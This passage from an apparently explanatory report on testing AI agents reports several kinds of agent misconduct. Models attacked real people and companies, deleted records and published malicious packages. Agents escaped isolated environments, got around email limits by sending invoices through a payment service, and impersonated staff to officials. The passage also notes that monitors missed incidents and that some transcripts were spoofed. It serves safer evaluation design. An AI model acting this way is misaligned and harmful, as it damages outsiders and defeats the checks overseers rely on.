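Later experiments suggested that this belief was a weak excuse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The attack rate did not fall when the researchers rewrote the summary of its work so far to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the test, according to *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*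 (The Indian Express, 2026). Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the transcript, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0–13% for three other models, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026).

The targets in these replays were simulated, so the results can't settle what the model believed in July. But its conclusion changed little with the evidence it received. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat such attacks as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

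Some observers thought the institute should have expected the attacks. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with internet access and no filters attacked real targets. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, defended the experiment as reasonable practice but said that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start.

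Willison is right about the open connection. The agents needed the internet to download tools, but a restricted network could have allowed that with little loss of realism. The institute already used such controls in all its other evaluations. The fake identities were harder to foresee, and the institute had not expected deception this severe.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its highest-risk cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and revising its test designs. The institute had also announced plans for an independent review by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, but METR does not appear to have published one by early December 2026.

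### Environments that were supposed to be closed

AISI deliberately opened its test to the internet, but other testers believed theirs were closed. Anthropic (2026) describes four incidents in hacking exercises built by one outside partner. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) names the partner as Irregular, a private security firm. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

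In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. An internal research model stopped its attack after identifying the systems as real, but it usually continued when Anthropic replayed the situation.

Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models believed that the internet was part of the exercise. In September it withdrew that judgment and concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. A search of about 141,000 transcripts missed the fourth incident, so Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million and found no others as severe.

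OpenAI had a similar problem in a test with Irregular. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, the name of a fictional target happened to match a real web domain, and the model exploited the real site. In a separate OpenAI incident, the environment was isolated, but agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI attributes that incident mainly to an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards.

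noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that METR spent six days at OpenAI, unpaid, investigating the Hugging Face incident. About 700 agents had taken part in the attack. Of the transcripts METR examined, 7% were spoofed, which is another reason to record agents' actions from outside. Anthropic has also signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents.

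### Seven agents with $300 each

A retailer's tests can harm outsiders even if, unlike hacking exercises, they don't ask for an attack. Bottleneck Labs harmed strangers in a test that gave seven AI agents an ordinary commercial goal, according to its own report, *7 AI models ran real businesses* (September 2026), which includes the agents' full records. Each agent had an unlocked computer, an email address, an account for invoicing customers, $300 in a real bank account and an instruction to make as much money as it could. In 72 hours the agents sent 2,797 emails and invoiced strangers for $12,431, but earned nothing.

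Qwen 3.8 sent $12,350 of those invoices. It had set up a service that audited public code, and it emailed the code's owners until it hit limits on outgoing mail. It then sent 50 invoices for work nobody had ordered, because the payment company would email them to the recipients. Grok 4.5 got around its email limit the same way and sent invoices for $81. It had also emailed job seekers, one of whom complained publicly of getting about three messages a day. Bottleneck Labs stopped the runs after it learned of the complaints and voided the invoices.

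The seven bank accounts held $2,100, of which the agents spent about $360. The limit on each account worked, but it only capped what the company could lose, not what the agents could demand from other people. Those demands came to almost six times the money in the accounts. Similarly, the email limits failed because the agents had another channel that the limits didn't cover. Bottleneck Labs had already seen what it called "fairly destructive behavior" in an earlier experiment, so it had reason to have a person check messages before they were sent.

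### What each safeguard gives up

| Safeguard | What it can prevent | Realism lost | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed replica | All contact with outsiders | Real people's reactions, and any fault that nobody copied | Payments move no money, and outgoing emails go to a folder |
| Read-only connection | Changes to live records | The consequences of the agent's actions | The agent reads today's orders but can't mark one as refunded |
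| Restricted network | Contact with services not on a list | Services that the tester didn't foresee | The agent can reach the courier's tracking page and nothing else |
| Spending limit | Large losses for the tester | Large payments, and long runs of small ones | All payments together stop at $500 |
| Live monitoring | Harm that continues unnoticed | Little, until someone stops a run | An email to an unknown address halts the test |
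| Human release of messages | Harmful messages that the reader recognises | Speed, and the effect of the agent's unedited words | A clerk reads each email before it leaves |

A closed replica protects outsiders best, and some researchers want it to be the default for dangerous models. InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) describes an open letter with 499 signatures, including Geoffrey Hinton's and Yoshua Bengio's. The letter asks organisations to start by disconnecting models capable of cyberattacks from the internet. OpenAI now uses a stored copy of the web when it trains its most advanced models, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. A test of a refund agent would lose almost no realism with a stored copy, because the agent rarely needs current web pages. It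 would lose more realism with simulated tools and customers.

A read-only connection can still leak information. An agent that types a customer's name and address into an outside search page changes no records, but it gives those details to the page's owner. A restricted network has a similar weakness if its list names only websites. An agent may have a good reason to download code from GitHub, the site where Mythos 5 approached the maintainer, but no reason to post there, so the list should specify actions as well as sites. In ten voluntary practices described in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, NIST and two US security agencies recommend a strict list of permitted connections, with all traffic passing through a monitored gateway.

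Live monitoring reduces realism the least, but its value depends on what the monitor checks. When Anthropic tested its newer monitors on records of its own incidents, those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Another kind, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. The retailer's monitor should therefore respond to facts such as an unknown email address, regardless of the agent's explanation for using it.

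Having a person approve the agent's actions before they take effect works only if that person reads carefully, and most of Anthropic's paid testers let a dangerous command through. Human approval can also make the agent look better than it is. If a clerk removes another customer's address from an email before sending it, that customer is safe, but the agent has still failed. The retailer should therefore keep the agent's original email and score that version.

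Clear instructions don't make a test less realistic if the live agent will have the same ones. They sharply reduced GPT-6 Astra's attacks in the simulated hacking exercise, but even the few that remained would be too many against real targets. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, warns against relying on prompts alone and advises testers to limit permissions, use credentials that expire quickly and rehearse an emergency shutdown.

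### Containing the refund agent

The retailer can run most of its simulated month in a closed replica, but it should first check that the replica is actually closed. A staff member could try, from inside the replica, to send an email and a one-dollar payment to outside accounts that the retailer owns. Both attempts should fail. The invented customers also need email addresses that can't belong to anyone, such as addresses ending in ".invalid". Nobody can register a domain with that ending, so a message to one of these addresses can't reach a stranger even if it leaves the replica.

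AISI now checks that its tasks can be solved within the rules. The retailer shouldn't require this of every task, because a large claim that arrives while the supervisor is on holiday may have no prompt solution within the rules, and the retailer wants to know what the agent does then. A stuck agent is more likely to look for a way around its limits, as the retailer's agent did when it split the $260 refund, so the retailer most needs a closed replica and a monitor for these runs.

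If the replica leaves an important question unanswered, the retailer can add one live connection at a time. It could let the agent read the courier's real tracking page, with every other live connection closed, to see whether the agent can handle the real data. It could send the agent's emails to volunteers, after a clerk has read them, to see how people react. Only a trial with consenting customers would need the live payment tool, which should have a low limit on each claim and on the total. The retailer should also limit how many messages the agent can send to any one person across all channels combined.

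### Consent and notice

A company that hires people to attack its systems can give them permission to attack only what it owns. The retailer can accept risks to its own order database, but not on behalf of the courier or a customer whose address the agent finds. Testers can ask for consent in advance only if they know whom the agent can reach. No one could have asked the maintainer in the AISI incident, because nobody knew the agent would choose that project. A restricted network makes harm less likely and also lets testers know whom to ask.

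Asking for consent also changes the test, because a maintainer who expects fake reviewers will examine reviewers' comments more carefully. To keep some of the secrecy of the banks' tests, the retailer could ask 200 customers to agree that they may receive a test message at some point in the next two months. They would not know which message was the test, though they would probably read all of them more carefully than usual.

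When a test accidentally affects outsiders, the tester can still notify them promptly. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the users the agents had dealt with. Notice matters because victims may not discover the activity on their own, and they can hardly change exposed passwords or warn their own users until they know about it. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), two organisations that Anthropic contacted had not detected the activity.

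If an outside firm runs the test, the retailer may depend on that firm for this information. SC Media's commentary raises the question of whether a testing firm that discovers a configuration error months later could tell a client which runs were affected. In the contract, the retailer can require the firm to provide this information, list forbidden systems, and set the conditions for stopping the test. It should also prepare the notice before the test begins. If a customer receives a stray email promising a $180 refund, both the customer and the clerk who takes the customer's call need to know whether the money is coming.

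## Trials with real staff and customers

A closed replica protects outsiders by excluding them, so it can't show how the retailer's own clerks and customers will respond to the agent. A field trial exposes some of these people to the agent. In shadow operation, the agent makes decisions but nobody acts on them. In a supervised pilot, a person approves each decision before it takes effect. In a limited release, the agent acts alone within narrow limits. A randomised trial assigns customers, usually in larger numbers, by chance to the agent or the old arrangement to measure the difference the agent makes.

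### Shadow operation

The retailer sends the agent a copy of each claim as it arrives. The agent reads the order database through a read-only connection and writes its decision to a log. Clerks handle the claims as usual. They can't see the log, because a clerk who has seen the agent's decision may simply adopt it.

Unlike the simulated month, a shadow month includes whatever happens, such as 300 claims in a week for a new kettle with a faulty switch. The records are also already as a live agent would find them, so they don't need the reconstruction that a replay requires.

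Suppose the agent and the clerks decide the same 2,500 claims in a week and disagree on 150. Their 94% agreement rate isn't the agent's accuracy, because clerks make mistakes too. A senior clerk could review the 150 disputed claims without knowing who made which decision, and might find the agent right in 90 and the clerks right in 60. The senior clerk should also review some of the claims on which they agreed, in case both made the same mistake.

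Shadow operation is a poor test of conversations. The agent can write a request for a photograph but can't send it, so the customer answers the clerk's question instead. Claims the agent would have escalated also never reach the clerks' queue, so the retailer can't see whether its staff could handle them.

### Supervised pilot

The retailer now gives the agent 500 real claims a month, and a clerk checks each proposed reply and payment. This changes the clerks' work for the first time, but may not make it much faster. Suppose a clerk takes four minutes to decide a claim alone, three minutes to check a correct proposal and ten minutes to sort out a wrong one. If 10% of the proposals are wrong, the clerk spends an average of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = 3.7 minutes on each claim, which is 18 seconds less than deciding it alone.

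In a 2026 essay for MIT Technology Review, Angela Aristidou, a professor at University College London, describes radiology staff in California and on the outskirts of London who used highly ranked AI tools for reading scans. The staff needed extra time to interpret the output alongside their hospital's reporting standards and national regulations. A test that scores only the reading of the scan does not measure that extra time. Aristidou observed the staff but did not run a controlled comparison, so the account explains how delays can arise but not how large or common they are.

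A pilot can also measure how well the clerks catch the agent's mistakes. The retailer could mix 40 deliberately wrong proposals in with the agent's own. If the clerks stop 28 of them, they catch 70%. If 2% of the agent's own proposals are wrong and the clerks miss 30% of those, about 0.6% of claims would end in a wrong decision, or three of the 500 claims each month. The real figure could be higher, because the agent's own mistakes may be harder to spot than planted ones and the clerks may become less careful after the pilot ends.

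### Limited release

In a limited release, the agent might pay claims of up to $50 for one customer in twenty, with a monthly limit on its total payments. Clerks review its decisions afterwards. Customers now get the agent's unedited replies within seconds, and the retailer can see how they respond. Some will give up, some will dispute the charge with their bank, and some will discover that the agent accepts blurry photographs and tell others. Bank disputes can take weeks to arrive, so a two-week release would end before the retailer learned about many of the agent's mistakes.

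The trial's limits affect what the retailer can conclude from it. If the agent handles only small claims from long-standing customers, a month of good results is little evidence of how it would handle $200 claims from new accounts. Fraudsters may also ignore an agent that few customers can reach, then target it after the full launch.

### Project Vend

Andon Labs built Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business for AI agents to run, then worked with Anthropic to try the task with a real refrigerator in Anthropic's office. In spring 2025, an agent nicknamed Claudius, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the products, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. In this limited release, most customers were Anthropic employees, Andon Labs restocked the shelves and played the wholesaler, and the agent's email tool couldn't reach anyone outside the trial.

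The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It told customers to pay into an account it had made up. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others did the same, and the agent sold metal cubes at a loss. Customers also talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its staff discount, the agent announced an end to the codes, but it was offering them again within days. For about a day it also wrote as though it were a person, and promised to deliver products while wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic could not determine what caused this.

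A simulation can include customers who haggle, but its builder would have had to imagine a craze for tungsten cubes.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. The agent also got software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for checking suppliers, and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. It could create payment links, so customers paid before it ordered anything. The developers also required it to research a new product's price and delivery time before quoting either. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but these were more realistic, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic counts the research requirement among the most effective changes.

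A second agent, in the role of chief executive, helped much less. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and the agent approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. Discounts alone would have made it look successful. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses. A third agent, which designed and ordered custom clothing, worked better, which Anthropic attributes partly to the clear separation between its job and the shopkeeper's.

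Even with the tools and procedures, the agents misjudged what they were allowed to do. Both the shopkeeper and the chief executive were ready to agree a fixed price for onions to be delivered in January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When another report came in, of shoplifting, the shopkeeper tried to hire the employee who made it as a guard for $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the wage was below California's minimum. During a vote on the chief executive's name, an employee persuaded the shopkeeper, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for one option. The shopkeeper ended up announcing that a member of staff had been elected chief executive. People still had to approve every purchase.

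The improvement in profits is hard to attribute to any one cause because the models, instructions and tools all changed within a few months, and customers had begun to tire of asking for discounts. Anthropic eventually let reporters at the Wall Street Journal run the shop in their newsroom, partly because its own staff had lost interest in tricking the agent. The retailer can expect its clerks and customers to test a new agent's limits in the first weeks and then lose interest, so the agent's results may improve even if the agent stays the same.

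### The Stockholm café

Andon Labs has since opened two businesses to the public. Its café in Stockholm started in mid-April 2026 with a budget of about $21,000 and an agent called Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini. The agent advertised jobs, arranged electricity and internet, and opened accounts with wholesalers, while human baristas made the coffee. By mid-May the café had spent more than $16,000 and made $5,700 in sales, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). Some of the spending was on setup.

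The agent often bought useless supplies. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Andon Labs lists 120 eggs for a café without a stove, 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, and 6,000 napkins. The baristas put the oddest deliveries on a shelf where customers could see them. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspected that the agent forgot its earlier orders once they no longer fit in its context window. A long enough simulation could have exposed that fault, which depends only on the agent and the length of the job.

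Many services in Sweden require BankID, a digital identity that the agent did not have. tportal's *Kafićem u Stockholmu upravlja AI* reports that the agent therefore picked suppliers that didn't ask for one, and signed a three-year electricity contract without comparing prices. While applying for an alcohol licence, it emailed officials under the names of Andon Labs employees because it concluded that officials would take a real person more seriously. When someone objected, it promised to stop, then did it again under another employee's name. An email tool that locked the sender's name would have prevented this more reliably than the promise.

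Andon Labs later moved the agent to a newer OpenAI model, according to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), but a visitor in November found no fresh food in the café. The agent had stopped ordering pastries after detecting in the summer that they were going to waste. Only wrapped chocolate balls remained, and one barista said groups of office workers and families came in at lunchtime, asked for food and left. The café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many of those days the model cost at least as much to run as the café took in, according to Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (2026).

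The café's agent could easily measure wasted pastries, but it had no record of customers who left without buying anything. The same could happen at the refund desk, where an agent that asks for three photographs will pay fewer false claims, but honest customers who give up will appear in the figures only as dropped claims. The baristas knew what was going wrong in the café, so the retailer should regularly ask its clerks what they are seeing as well as checking the figures.

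Andon Labs' other business, a shop in San Francisco, had also lost money after five months. Its $100,000 budget had shrunk to a little over $60,000, and its revenue of about $20,000 roughly equalled the cost of the AI, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). The agent managing the shop was lenient and let 27 late arrivals pass without a warning. But Andon Labs had to step in several times because the agent did not reliably follow labour law unless the employees themselves paid attention.

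Staff in a trial need protection from this kind of mistake. Fortune (2026) reports that the shop's two full-time workers are legally employed by Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay. The retailer could similarly promise that no clerk will lose pay or receive a bad review because of the agent's actions during the trial. Andon Labs did less for people outside its businesses. Willison objects that the police and suppliers who had to deal with the café agent's mistakes had never agreed to take part.

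The café's losses alone do not show whether a human manager would have done better. New cafés often lose money, and Andon Labs did not run a second café with a human manager on the same street and with the same budget. The eggs and the borrowed names are still failures by any standard.

### Randomised trials

A randomised trial supplies the missing comparison. The retailer could assign each customer by lot to the agent or to the clerks for three months, and then calculate

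effect = average outcome for customers assigned to the agent − average outcome for customers assigned to clerks

The retailer should assign customers, rather than individual claims, to the agent or the clerks, so that someone with two claims doesn't deal with both. If 80% of the agent's group and 76% of the clerks' group get the right decision within a week, the estimated effect is 4 percentage points. The agent's group must include customers who refused to deal with the agent and demanded a person. Otherwise, the retailer would be comparing its more patient customers with everyone in the clerks' group.

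The two groups can also affect each other. If the agent escalates many claims to the clerks who serve the other group, both groups wait longer, and the comparison understates the harm. If the agent reduces the clerks' workload, the other group also gets faster service, and the comparison understates the benefit. The retailer can reduce both problems by giving each group its own clerks.

Even a well-run trial measures the effect in only one setting, as three 2026 trials of AI tutors suggest. Their results are in standard deviations, which measure how widely students' scores spread around the average.

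| Trial | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* | Eight weeks of teacher-led use of a Gemini tutor | Mathematics scores up by 0.26 standard deviations |
| Oreopoulos and Low, *One Click Away* | Khan Academy with an AI tutor in 18 Tennessee middle schools | Small gains |
| Liu and colleagues, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* | Course sections taught by 30 instructors at a US university | Final grades down by 0.37 standard deviations |

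If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile, and a fall of 0.37 would move the same student to about the 36th. Google DeepMind estimates that the gain in Sierra Leone equals more than a year of typical progress, and that stronger students benefited most. In Tennessee, students seldom used the AI tutor, and the gains resembled those from Khan Academy without it.

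The setting cannot be credited with the whole difference, because the tools, study designs and students' ages also differed, and a mathematics test measures something different from a final grade. Still, teachers led the sessions in Sierra Leone, so a school that read only that result would probably expect too much from just giving students a login. The Tennessee result also shows why use matters as much as quality. If a tool raises scores by 0.30 standard deviations for the students who use it, but only one in ten does, the average gain is 0.03. Similarly, the refund agent could work well and still save little if most customers ask for a clerk.

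### NIST's ARIA pilot

After several kinds of test, the retailer will have scores on written cases, reports from attackers, clerks' judgments and customers' ratings. NIST has tried to combine such evidence in one assessment. Its pilot covered seven applications from five organisations, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. The applications were chatbots for three scenarios:

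- *TV Spoilers*: discuss a series without revealing later episodes.
- *Meal Planner*: suggest food that fits the user's diet.
- *Pathfinder*: give factual travel advice.

Each scenario in the *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) stands in for a more serious risk. For example, withholding the ending of a television series is similar to protecting private data, and NIST can test whether a chatbot does it without using anyone's private data.

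NIST tested AI applications at three levels. Model testing used fixed prompts to confirm that an application could do what its developers claimed. In red teaming, people tried to make it break its rules. In field testing, people used it for an ordinary purpose, such as planning a trip, and then filled in a questionnaire. Seven trained annotators labelled the resulting 508 dialogues. They could not always tell whether an application had broken a rule, and in one set of 741 judgments they chose "unable to determine" 111 times.

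A measurement tree combines the labels and ratings into a risk score from 0 to 10, where higher is worse. Individual questions are at the bottom, such as whether an answer contained a risk or whether the user found it accurate. The scores that NIST published for three applications all fit the same calculation:

1. Average the scores from the experts' labels at each level of testing.
2. Take the median, or middle value, of the scores from users' ratings.
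3. Average the expert and user scores. Model testing has no users, so the expert score stands alone.
4. Use the highest of the three levels as the overall score.

For one Pathfinder application, this gives:

| | Expert labels | User ratings | Score for the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | – | 0.72 |
| Red teaming | 3.52 | 2.24 | 2.88 |
| Field testing | 3.06 | 1.67 | 2.36 |

The overall risk score is 2.88, but a buyer who saw only the model testing would have seen 0.72. Ordinary users encountered almost as much risk as attackers did. The model testing score comes from a script of only five prompts about a trip to Baltimore, while the TV Spoilers script had three and the Meal Planner script eight. Schwartz and colleagues planned a small set because they assumed that developers had already tested their models thoroughly, so the low score is weak evidence that fixed prompts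 miss risks in general. In the published Meal Planner example, the fixed prompts produced the highest score of the three levels, 6.30, against 2.80 in field testing. Those prompts included requests involving a nut allergy and coeliac disease, which many ordinary users would never mention. NIST warns against comparing the three applications because each did a different task.

The separate branches can explain a problem that the total doesn't show. Field testers of the TV Spoilers application gave it a risk score of 0 for revealing spoilers but 5 for being unhelpful, incomplete and unsatisfying. The application seems to have avoided spoilers by telling people too little.

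Averaging expert and user scores is harder to defend. The Pathfinder users gave lower risk scores than the experts in both tests with people, which lowered the combined score, but a traveller may not know that a recommended bus doesn't exist. At the refund desk, a customer who receives $85 by mistake will be pleased, so the retailer should report satisfaction and wrong payments separately. NIST plans to explore different weights and add measures of uncertainty.

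The field testing was also quite different from real use. Participants were told to imagine that they wanted to plan a trip and were asked how likely they were to take it, but they did not have to travel. The testing was therefore better suited to studying how people talk to a chatbot than what happens when they act on its advice. In September 2026, NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which sets out the components of this kind of evaluation for people who want to run one.

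### Legal schemes for live testing

Some regulators have created formal routes for testing AI on the public. Article 60 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets developers test certain high-risk systems in real conditions before putting them on the market. These include systems that screen job applicants, grade students or assess credit. The developer must submit a plan to the national authority. If the authority doesn't respond within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law rules that out. A test may last up to six months, and the developer can extend it once by up to six more.

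The EU AI Act normally requires participants in these trials to give informed consent. They can withdraw without giving a reason and ask the developer to delete their data. Qualified people must oversee the test, and the developer must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Some decisions are harder to reverse than others. A retailer can pay a wrongly refused refund later, but a rejected applicant can't get a job that has already gone to someone else. The European Commission proposed amendments to the Act in November 2025, so a company planning such a test should check whether these conditions have changed.

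Britain's Financial Conduct Authority runs a narrower scheme, AI Live Testing, for financial firms that already use an AI system with customers or are close to doing so. Firms get support from the regulator's staff and from Advai, a company that tests AI. The first group, announced in December 2025, included NatWest, Monzo and Santander.

An ordinary refund agent falls outside both schemes, because refunds are not on the EU's list of high-risk uses and the retailer is not a financial firm. The EU scheme could apply if the retailer also used the system to rate its clerks' performance, since the list covers the monitoring of workers. Even for uses that are not high-risk, the Act requires developers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI unless it is obvious. The retailer therefore can't make the comparison with clerks fairer by hiding the AI from its European customers, and any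 difference it measures will partly reflect how those customers react to being told.

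## What the tests cost and how many runs are needed

The retailer could use written cases, a simulated month, replayed messages, hired attackers and several kinds of trial, but doing all of them thoroughly could cost more than the refund agent saves. Suppose a clerk costs $30 an hour and takes four minutes to decide a claim. Each claim then costs $2 in clerks' time, so on 10,000 claims a month the agent can save at most $20,000, less its own running costs.

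### Where the money goes

Builders of simulated workplaces may spend most of their budget before the first run. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) reports that 20 people spent about 3,000 hours over more than two months creating the 175 tasks of its simulated software firm. That is about 17 hours a task, or $180,000 in total at an assumed $60 an hour. The best agent tested cost an average of $4.20 a task, so one pass through all 175 tasks cost about $735.

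Commercial prices vary widely. For an Epoch AI post, Barber and Denain gathered information from 18 people in the industry that builds environments for training AI. They report prices of about $20,000 for a replica of a website, around $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack, and $200 to $2,000 for each task. The buyers are mostly AI labs with large training budgets. A retailer that already has a test version of its order system could pay far less.

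AI is also making test environments cheaper to build. *WebAnything* (2026) used AI to create them from websites at an average recorded model cost of $2.63 per site, excluding setup, some model calls and the computing needed to run the browsers. But a company's web pages are easier to copy than its rules about who may approve what, and an agent can perform better in a simplified copy than it would in the real system.

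*WorkWorlds* measured this effect in a simulated pharmaceutical company. Two experts each selected the files needed for eight tasks, typically nine files, although some employees could see 775. Agents met 76.7% of the grading criteria when given the experts' files. When given everything the employee could see, they met 68.0%, because they found the necessary evidence less often. Replacing one expert's selection with the other's changed the result by an average of 6.6 percentage points. A retailer that copies only the relevant records to save money would not be testing how well the agent searches for them, however many times it ran the test.

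Using private data makes tests more expensive. The pharmaceutical company's records came from a real firm, so the researchers had to rewrite them and remove identifying details. *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026) started with 5,291 candidate tasks from an AI startup's workplace sessions and ended with 852 usable ones. Public conversations are a cheaper source of material for replay.

Published computing costs range from cents to tens of thousands of dollars. *STAGE-Claw* (2026) tests personal assistants, and *FutureSim* (2026) has agents respond to a replay of world events. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents up to three hours for each technical task. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks.

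| Source | What the price covers | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| *STAGE-Claw* | One task with one model | $0.17 to $6.55 |
| *FutureSim* | One long simulation, on two models that charge by use | About $50 and $150 |
| Li and colleagues | All 77 tasks once, with the cheapest and the most expensive model | $285 and $30,581 |
| Kapoor and Stroebl | 21,730 runs | About $40,000 |

Each run on the leaderboard cost less than $2, but Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) calculates that running the whole leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000. Higher spending doesn't reliably produce better results. On one web-browsing benchmark, an agent scored 40% for $1,577 and another scored 42% for $171.

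In the three-hour tests, 83% to 99% of each model's spending went on tasks it never solved, and the third hour accounted for about half of all spending but only 21% of the solutions. *EarlyEval* (2026) saves money by predicting a run's outcome early so that testers can stop it. However, AISI's *More compute, more capability* warns that capping compute changes the measured capability. With a one-hour limit, one model that Li and colleagues tested would have ranked ninth instead of fourth. The retailer should also let stuck runs continue, since those may be the ones in which the agent evades its limits.

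People's time is expensive too. *APEX-Agents* drew on 256 professionals. As a check, experts redid from scratch 96 tasks they had not worked on, which took about 130 hours, and 10% of those tasks had a minor fault. Security work also means paying attackers wages or, in a competition, prize money. A tester's accounts can also leave out the burden a realistic trial puts on other people. Bottleneck Labs spent roughly $2,800 on computing, but its agents also caused trouble for strangers.

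### Short windows and limited access

Outside evaluators may lack the time to test a new model even when they have the money. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some testers had only days with a model before its release, down from weeks. They often shared a single connection with other testers and soon reached its usage limits. Larger security benchmarks were also becoming too expensive to build. One evaluation company said that to make a harder version of a popular benchmark, it would have to buy details of unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

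Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that the short windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks result from the arrangement being voluntary. Evaluators have to stay on good terms with the companies they assess. If each run takes an hour and the connection allows ten at once, a five-day window permits at most 1,200 runs, however much the evaluator can spend.

In September 2026 six of the companies pledged to work with an independent outside evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), but no uniform rules govern that work. OpenAI also said it would let outside groups test models during training, though it had named no partner and set no terms of access, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat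 Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but found that the agreements gave them less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

The retailer has an easier task because it can test a released model for as long as it likes. But its supplier's usage limits could stretch a week of testing into a month, and each month of delay costs the retailer up to $20,000 in savings.

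### How many runs show that a failure is rare

If the agent fails with probability p in each independent run, the chance that it completes n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The largest failure rate that remains plausible after n clean runs is the one that makes this chance 5%. For small p, that gives the 95% upper bound:

p ≈ 3/n

To show that the refund agent makes a wrong payment in less than 0.1% of runs, the retailer needs about 3,000 runs with no wrong payments. That costs $15,000 at an assumed $5 a run and $150,000 at an assumed $50. The $5 figure is within the range for *STAGE-Claw*, and the $50 figure is close to the average of $48 a task that Li and colleagues report. A clerk decides a claim for $2, so if the agent itself accounted for most of the $5, it would cost more than the clerk and the retailer could stop testing. The $5 figure therefore makes sense only if most of it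 pays for simulated customers and grading.

A good agent can easily fail this test. If its true failure rate is 0.05%, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. After one failure in n runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.7/n, so a test that allows one failure needs about 4,700 runs. The retailer should fix the number of runs and permitted failures in advance, because the bound no longer holds if testing continues until the result looks good.

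The number of runs also depends heavily on the rate the retailer wants to rule out. The retailer set a 1% limit on wrong payments before the simulation, and about 300 clean runs are enough for that limit, at a cost of $1,500 or $15,000. The outside evaluator, with 1,200 runs, could show a rate below 0.25%.

A wrong-payment rate of 0.1% would mean ten wrong payments a month, worth at most $2,000. Spending $150,000 to rule out a higher rate would be hard to justify for payments alone, but it might be reasonable for a failure that exposes customers' addresses.

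### Why repeats add less than new scenarios

Suppose the retailer writes 100 scenarios and runs each one 30 times. It has 3,000 runs, but they are not independent, because an agent that handles a scenario correctly once will probably do so again. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the runs of one scenario are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and 1 if every run of a scenario gives the same result. With n runs in total and m runs of each scenario, the number of independent runs that would be equally informative is

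n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ = 0.2, the retailer's 3,000 runs provide as much information as 3,000/(1 + 29 × 0.2), or about 441, independent runs. The table compares four ways to divide 3,000 runs and gives the approximate upper bound on the failure rate for each if no run fails.

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Equivalent independent runs | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.10% |
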